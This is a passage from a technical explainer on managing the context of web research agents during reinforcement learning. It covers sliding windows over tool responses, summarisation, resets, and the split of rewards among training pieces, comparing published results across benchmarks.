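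With no extra turns, the limit can never rise, because successful attempts can't be longer than the current limit and so neither can their 90th percentile. In the experiment, the limit fell to about 7 turns. Adding ten extra turns prevents this on AppWorld, where slightly harder tasks need slightly longer attempts, but ten may not be enough for research questions on which the next success needs 30 more turns.

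Research agents pose a further problem because most of their successes are short. In *Search More, Think Less*, only about a tenth of the right answers found with a 300-turn limit needed more than 100 turns. A rule based on the 90th percentile ignores roughly the longest tenth of successes, so it could set the limit too low for the searches that need more turns.

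## Can managing the context take the place of a longer one?

Old web pages take up most of a research agent's context, and the agent has usually finished with them, so a developer can remove or shorten old material during the search instead of raising the context limit. In one set of tests, summarising the history helped about as much as making the context one and a half to two times as long. In another, hiding old pages worked better than a context four times as long. But removing material makes some strong models perform worse. It also changes what ends an attempt and how the training system has to divide the reward.

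### How DeepMiner's window works

Tang and colleagues found that a tool response mostly affects the agent's next decision and has little effect on what it writes many turns later. DeepMiner therefore keeps everything the agent has written but only the latest few tool responses. It replaces each older response with the note "Previous tool output skipped. Rerun tool if needed."

The window has a size $W$ of 5 and a step $S$ of 3. The agent sees at most five tool responses in full. When a sixth arrives, the system hides the oldest three, and the agent carries on until it again has five in view. After the $t$-th response triggers a removal, the first one still visible is number

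$$b = \max(1,\; t - W + S)$$

so the sixth response hides numbers 1 to 3, the ninth hides 4 to 6, and so on. (The paper's description has the first removal at the fifth response, but its formulas for training fit a removal at the sixth.)

Without a window, each turn adds the agent's own text, $r$ tokens, and a tool response of $m$ tokens. With the window, only the agent's text accumulates, and the context after $T$ turns is at most about

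$$p + rT + Wm$$

where $p$ is the prompt. Take the earlier example of a 2,000-token prompt and 2,500 tokens per turn, and suppose 250 of those are the agent's. A 32,000-token context then holds about 75 turns instead of 12. Tang and colleagues report nearly 100, so their agent probably wrote a little less per turn or read shorter pages.

The context still grows, but more slowly. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares hiding old tool responses with having a language model summarise them. The two methods cost about the same, but hiding old responses compressed the context more, especially early in an attempt. In simulations of longer attempts, summaries should eventually compress it more, because each new summary shrinks the whole history, while hiding tool responses never removes the agent's own text.

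### Splitting an attempt for training

The window complicates the update because the first three pages were already hidden when the agent wrote its eighth response. Training on the full record would adjust that response as though the agent could still see those pages. Training on the final context would adjust the earliest responses as though the agent had never seen the pages they were based on.

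DeepMiner avoids both mistakes by building a separate training sequence for each state of the context. An attempt with $T$ tool calls gives

$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{T - W}{S} \right\rfloor + 1$$

sequences. With 20 tool calls, that is six.

| Piece | Tool responses hidden | Agent responses trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 7 to 9 |
| 3 | 1 to 6 | 10 to 12 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 13 to 15 |
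| 5 | 1 to 12 | 16 to 18 |
| 6 | 1 to 15 | 19 to 21 |

Response 21 is the final answer. Each piece also contains everything the agent wrote earlier, which it needs as context, so without further masking the first response would count six times. From the second piece on, a mask excludes response $i$ from piece $k$ if

$$i < W + (k-2)\,S + 2$$

which is 7 for the second piece and 10 for the third. The update therefore includes each response exactly once, in the context the agent had when it wrote it. A step of 1 would keep the window fuller but would produce 16 pieces instead of six, and the system would have to process the earlier text again for each.

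Tang and colleagues still reward each attempt as a whole. They compare the final answers of eight complete attempts, compute one advantage for each attempt and assign it to all of that attempt's pieces. For example, if an attempt split into six pieces has an advantage of +1.73, each piece gets +1.73.

### What the window achieved

Tang and colleagues trained DeepMiner with the window in both stages, first on about 3,000 demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

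| Benchmark | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 21.2 | 33.5 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 28.0 | 40.1 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 53.0 | 62.0 |
| GAIA | 54.4 | 58.7 |

The best earlier open agent in their comparison scored 15.6 per cent on BrowseComp. But they didn't train an agent without the window, and they also used unusually hard training questions. The questions clearly mattered, since a model trained on demonstrations from HotpotQA, an older and easier dataset, scored 15.6 per cent on BrowseComp, against 21.2 for the equivalent DeepMiner model.

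Their test of gpt-oss-120b, with no extra training, isolates the window better. It compares three ways of handling the context on BrowseComp.

| Method | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 9.0 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Summarise with another model | 10.0 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| Sliding window | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The window did better with 32,000 tokens of context than either alternative did with 128,000, so for this model, on these questions, it took the place of a longer context. Its score doesn't change with more context because the model already gets close to its limit of 100 turns with 32,000 tokens.

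### The same agent trained without a window

Nong and colleagues did train agents both ways. Their window also keeps five tool responses in full, along with all the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but hides one old response each time a new one arrives. Both agents had a context limit of 128,000 tokens.

| Measure | With window | Without window |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls | 54.9 | 29.5 |
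| 95th percentile of tool calls | 97 | 67 |
| Average final context (tokens) | 19,303 | 51,255 |
| 95th percentile of final context (tokens) | 28,325 | 120,819 |
| Valid answers | 99.88% | 96.00% |
| XBench accuracy | 59.8% | 49.6% |
| WebWalkerQA accuracy | 35.9% | 30.0% |
| BrowseComp-ZH accuracy | 38.5% | 31.6% |

The agent with the window searched almost twice as much in less than half the context. The other agent's reward stayed flat during training, and the agent scored slightly below the original model on all three benchmarks.

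Truncation explains little of this gap in accuracy, because only 4 per cent of the second agent's attempts lacked a valid answer and the gap is larger than that on every benchmark. Nong and colleagues suggest that old search results interfere with the agent's next query even when the context has plenty of room for them. However, they tested each agent only under the conditions it had trained in. Turning on the window when testing the agent trained without one would show how much of the gap comes from learning and how much from a tidier context during the test.

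A window doesn't make the context limit irrelevant either. The agent that collapsed with 64,000 tokens had the same window.

### What the agent loses

Hiding a page is harmless if the agent has already written down what it needs. Nong and colleagues checked this by searching hidden tool responses for the correct answer or its aliases, then having a language model judge whether each match was real evidence and whether the agent had recorded it. They found evidence among the hidden responses in 55 attempts, and the agent had recorded it in 44 of those.

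| Tool calls in the attempt | Evidence found | Evidence recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 to 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 21 to 40 | 15 | 15 |
| More than 40 | 32 | 21 |

All 11 losses were in attempts of more than 40 calls, which is unlikely to be chance. If the 23 shorter attempts had lost evidence at the same rate of about one in three, the probability of seeing no losses among them would be about 1 in 16,000. So the window loses information mainly in the long searches that it makes possible.

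The check probably misses some losses, because it looks only for the answer. A page that ruled out a wrong candidate wouldn't contain the answer, and an agent that forgot such a page might investigate the same candidate again.

### Starting again from the question

Hiding pages doesn't help an agent that keeps rewording a bad query, because its own reasoning still accumulates. For such cases, Nong and colleagues tried a reset. When the agent had written 32,768 tokens without answering, the system deleted the whole search and restarted it from the original question. It could do so up to three times per attempt.

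The update uses only the final search, but the system has to pay for the others:

$$L_{\text{generated}} = L_{\text{active}} + \sum_{r=1}^{n} L_{\text{discard}}^{(r)}$$

Here $L_{\text{active}}$ is what the agent wrote after the last reset and $L_{\text{discard}}^{(r)}$ is what the $r$-th reset removed. Three resets in one attempt discard at least 98,304 tokens of the agent's own writing, and the agent trains on the rest. Training neither rewards nor punishes the discarded searches, as with masking a truncated attempt.

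Even so, the agent trained with resets produced fewer extremely long responses when tested without them. One likely reason is that training could reinforce a search of more than 32,768 tokens only if the attempt had already used up its three resets. Each token also took less time to generate during training. Accuracy rose from 38.5 to 40.4 per cent on BrowseComp-ZH, stayed at 35.9 on WebWalkerQA and fell from 59.8 to 57.5 on XBench. Each kind of training was run only once, so these differences could be noise.

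### Summarising at the limit

*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the agent's whole history with a summary when the context is nearly full. A separate model with 30 billion parameters writes the summary, and the agent continues with only the question and this summary. This can repeat whenever the context fills again.

Summarizing loses more than a window does because it also removes the agent's own reasoning. *ACM* (2026), a paper on agents that manage their own context, points out that the agent can't retrieve the original messages once they have been summarized. It can reopen a web page, but it will only do so if the summary gives it a reason to.

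Wu and colleagues also directly compared using summaries with using a longer context. They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent, at five context limits and raised the number of tool calls along with the limit.

| Context limit | Tool calls allowed | BrowseComp, no summary | BrowseComp, summary | BrowseComp-zh, no summary | BrowseComp-zh, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 40 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 41.2 | 43.8 |
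| 48,000 | 60 | 32.8 | 38.2 | 42.5 | 46.7 |
| 64,000 | 80 | 36.3 | 40.3 | 43.6 | 48.6 |
| 96,000 | 100 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 46.0 | 47.9 |
| 128,000 | 120 | 42.2 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 46.6 |

On BrowseComp, an agent that used summaries with a 32,000-token context did better than the plain agent with 48,000 tokens, but not better than the plain agent with 64,000. With summaries and 64,000 tokens, it beat the plain agent with 96,000 but not the one with 128,000. Summaries helped more on the Chinese questions, where the agent using them with 48,000 tokens beat the plain agent at every context length. The comparison may understate the benefit of summaries, because the agent with 32,000 tokens had to stop after 40 calls and might have caught up if allowed 120.

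Summaries helped this agent at 32,000 tokens far more than they helped gpt-oss-120b in Tang and colleagues' test, where they added only one point. The benefit depends heavily on the quality of the summariser. Wu and colleagues' specially trained summariser raised the accuracy of WebSailor-3B, a small search agent, on BrowseComp-zh from 8.2 to 13.7 per cent, but using the summariser's base model instead lowered accuracy to 6.9 per cent.

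They then trained three sizes of WebSailor to work from summaries, using 1,000 questions. They split each attempt at every summary and give each piece the advantage of the whole attempt, as DeepMiner does. The summariser isn't trained. The largest model's scores show what each change added.

| WebSailor-30B | GAIA | BrowseComp-zh | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no summaries | 45.0 | 23.9 | 12.8 |
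| No training, summaries in tests | 47.3 | 24.1 | 16.0 |
| Trained without summaries, tested without | 48.2 | 23.3 | 14.3 |
| Trained without summaries, tested with | 48.5 | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| Trained and tested with summaries | 48.5 | 33.3 | 18.3 |

The last two rows show the effect of the training. Across the three model sizes and three benchmarks, training with summaries scored an average of 2.4 points higher than ordinary training with summaries used only in the tests. Some of that gain may come from a higher limit on tool calls, which was 60 in training with summaries and 40 without. Each training step also took 33 to 69 per cent longer, because attempts that would have stopped at 32,000 tokens continued.

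*ContextPilot* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares several approaches on the same two search agents, all with roughly 32,000 tokens. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Method | WebSailor-7B | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, no further training | 25.5 | 42.9 |
| Drop the earliest messages | 27.3 | 43.1 |
| ReSum, no further training | 32.1 | 45.1 |
| Further training, no context tools | 35.8 | 47.9 |
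| Training with the agent's own summaries | 36.3 | 49.1 |
| ContextPilot | 38.3 | 50.1 |

ContextPilot gives the agent tools to take notes, delete messages, summarise them or fold its history, and trains it to choose among them. It ranked first, but most of the improvement over the two original agents came from ordinary training on the same 1,000 questions. Context management added 2.5 points for one agent and 2.2 for the other.

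### Showing only recent history

Dropping old messages without a summary is simpler still. Wu and colleagues kept only the latest 22,000 tokens whenever the context filled up. Compared with stopping at the limit, this lowered WebSailor-30B's accuracy from 45.0 to 40.1 per cent on GAIA and from 12.8 to 10.3 per cent on BrowseComp, but the 3-billion-parameter agent improved on all three benchmarks.

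Gao and colleagues nevertheless trained the largest ASearcher agent with even less history: the latest 25,000 characters of condensed thoughts and tool calls, or perhaps 6,000 tokens. If each turn took up 300 tokens, this history would hold the last 20 turns. At turn 100, it would be missing the first 80, including any candidates the agent had ruled out then and not mentioned since.

The agent also condenses each web page itself, and the reward trains it to do so. This answers one of Tang and colleagues' objections to summaries, that the summariser isn't part of the training. The agent's condensing could still be improved. When a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, condensed the pages in tests, accuracy rose from 51.1 to 56.4 per cent on xBench and by about two points on GAIA and Frames.

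ASearcher doesn't need DeepMiner's method of splitting attempts because its training formula already treats every turn as a separate input and output. Each response is paired with the context in which the agent wrote it, and all the responses share one advantage.

### Training short and testing long

All of these recipes manage the context in the same way during training and testing. RC3 (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately manages it only during training and gives the finished agent its full context. The method divides a long training attempt into short chunks. At each boundary, it keeps the question, the agent's first plan and the agent's last few turns of reasoning, and drops every tool response.

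They do this to save time. When they timed training steps for a 30-billion-parameter model with contexts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the time spent on tools rose roughly in proportion to the length of the attempt, but the time spent generating text rose faster. For each new token, the processor must read stored results for the whole context from memory, and in a long context this reading takes up most of the generation time. With 128,000 tokens, collecting attempts took more than 90 per cent of the time in each training step.

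Yang and colleagues report that RC3 nearly matches training on the full 128,000 tokens at about twice the speed. If collecting attempts takes 90 per cent of the time in a training step and the rest of the step takes as long as before, collection must be about 2.25 times as fast.

Before training, two agents scored about the same on GAIA with only the last five tool responses in context as with all of them. MiroThinker-30B scored 73.5 per cent with the last five and 72.0 with all, while Qwen3-30B scored 29.6 and 31.0. On 103 questions, each difference is one or two answers.

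RC3's result is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' efforts to make training match testing. Perhaps the mismatch matters less when old pages are missing in training and present in testing, since an agent that has learned to manage without them may ignore them. If the result holds for other agents, developers could train with a low context limit and still use a high one afterwards.

### When removal hurts

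In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a five-response window on models with 4 to 284 billion parameters, with a limit of 500 turns. The agent could reopen hidden pages from a store. The main benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, uses a fixed set of documents, so they could also vary the search engine. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent.

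| Model | Benchmark | Without window | With window | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, weak search engine | BrowseComp-Plus | 23.6 | 29.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9 | 74.6 | 53.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4 | 79.5 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.5 | 84.3 | 57.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7 | 79.6 | 48.3 |
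| gpt-oss-120b | xBench | 70.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GAIA | 72.8 | 68.0 | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues explain this with three cases. If the search engine rarely finds the right documents, managing the context has limited benefit. The window helps most when the engine finds the evidence but the model struggles to pick it out. A model that already does this well gains little and may lose a page it was still using.

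The pattern is only approximate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Tongyi DeepResearch started at almost the same accuracy, but one gained 3.8 points and the other lost 1.1. The largest loss, gpt-oss-120b's on GAIA, amounts to five questions. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences either. *ACM* reports that managing context had a measurable benefit only once a model could sustain long searches, citing a 4-billion-parameter model as an example. But Zhang and colleagues' model of the same size gained 10.8 points with the best search engine.

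A small average change can also hide large effects in both directions. With the window, Qwen3.5-35B corrected about three wrong answers for every right answer it lost, while gpt-oss-120b corrected about one. The questions that went from right to wrong took a lot of work, because the agent had to search again for pages it had already found.

The window usually does little harm because models give little attention to old tool responses. Tool responses made up more than 85 per cent of the content but received only about a quarter of the models' attention, while the models' own earlier reasoning received more than half. The latest tool response received about 10 per cent, the one before it 1.7 per cent and each older one about 0.7 per cent.

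These agents had no training with the window. An agent trained with one could learn to note down important details before they disappear, so it might lose less. But training also makes an agent more accurate, and a window that helps at the start of training could hinder the agent by the end. Testing checkpoints with the window on and off would show whether this happens.

### What ends an attempt instead

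Once the context stops filling up, another limit, usually the one on turns, has to end attempts that aren't making progress. DeepMiner's training limits were 60 turns and 40,000 tokens of context. With the token counts in the earlier example, 60 turns need only about 28,000 tokens, and the agent would have to write an average of almost 450 tokens per turn to reach the context limit first. ReSum could in principle continue forever, so it limits the number of tool calls and marks an attempt that reaches the limit as a failure.

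Some recipes also limit how often the system may shorten the context. *ECHO* (2026) gives an agent a context of 32,000 tokens and lets the system rebuild it up to five times. Each rebuild keeps the latest three turns and up to eight selected earlier ones. The agent can therefore use up to six contexts, or 192,000 tokens in total, before it must stop.

A turn limit is easier to handle than a context limit at the end of an attempt, because the agent normally still has room to give an answer, but it is harder for the agent to anticipate. DeepMiner's agent can count its earlier turns because they all stay in its context. After a ReSum summary, or once ASearcher's early history is gone, the agent can't tell how many turns it has used unless the system keeps count.

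### Sharing the reward among the pieces

Splitting attempts into pieces at each summary can unbalance the update. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and need no summary, while six are wrong and need three summaries each. Each right attempt is then one piece with an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong attempt is four pieces, each with an advantage of −0.58. Wu and colleagues' formula gives every piece equal weight, so the total push is 3.5 towards the right attempts and 13.9 away from the wrong ones. If every attempt had equal weight instead, both totals would be 3.5.

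Pan and colleagues calculate the average and standard deviation over pieces instead of attempts. With rewards of 1 and 0, the example would then have 2 right pieces out of 26. Each right piece would get an advantage of +3.46 and each wrong piece −0.29. The advantages again sum to zero, but the reinforcement for a right answer now depends on how often the other attempts had to shorten their context.

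Another difficulty is deciding which pieces of an attempt deserve the reward. An agent might find the key document, write a good note about it and then waste its last 40 turns. If the whole attempt gets a single advantage, training discourages the good note as well. *FALCA* splits each attempt at the points where the agent updates its context, and it also adds scores for individual turns. *ECHO* directs credit to the earlier turns that the agent selected when rebuilding its context.

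Pan and colleagues estimate the value of a piece by continuing from it several times and averaging the rewards of all the complete attempts that pass through it. A piece that leads to two right answers in four continuations gets a reward of 0.5, even if the original attempt failed. The system makes extra continuations mainly where the agent's edit changed the length of the context most or left the agent most uncertain about what to write next.

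In tests on long documents with an 8-billion-parameter model, this finer credit improved accuracy on all four benchmarks by 0.8 to 3.1 points compared with giving every piece the final reward. The gain was largest on BrowseComp-Plus, which has the longer inputs of the two benchmarks whose lengths Pan and colleagues report. The standard deviations over three test runs were mostly around one point, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it collects 128 pieces for every question, starting from only eight complete attempts.
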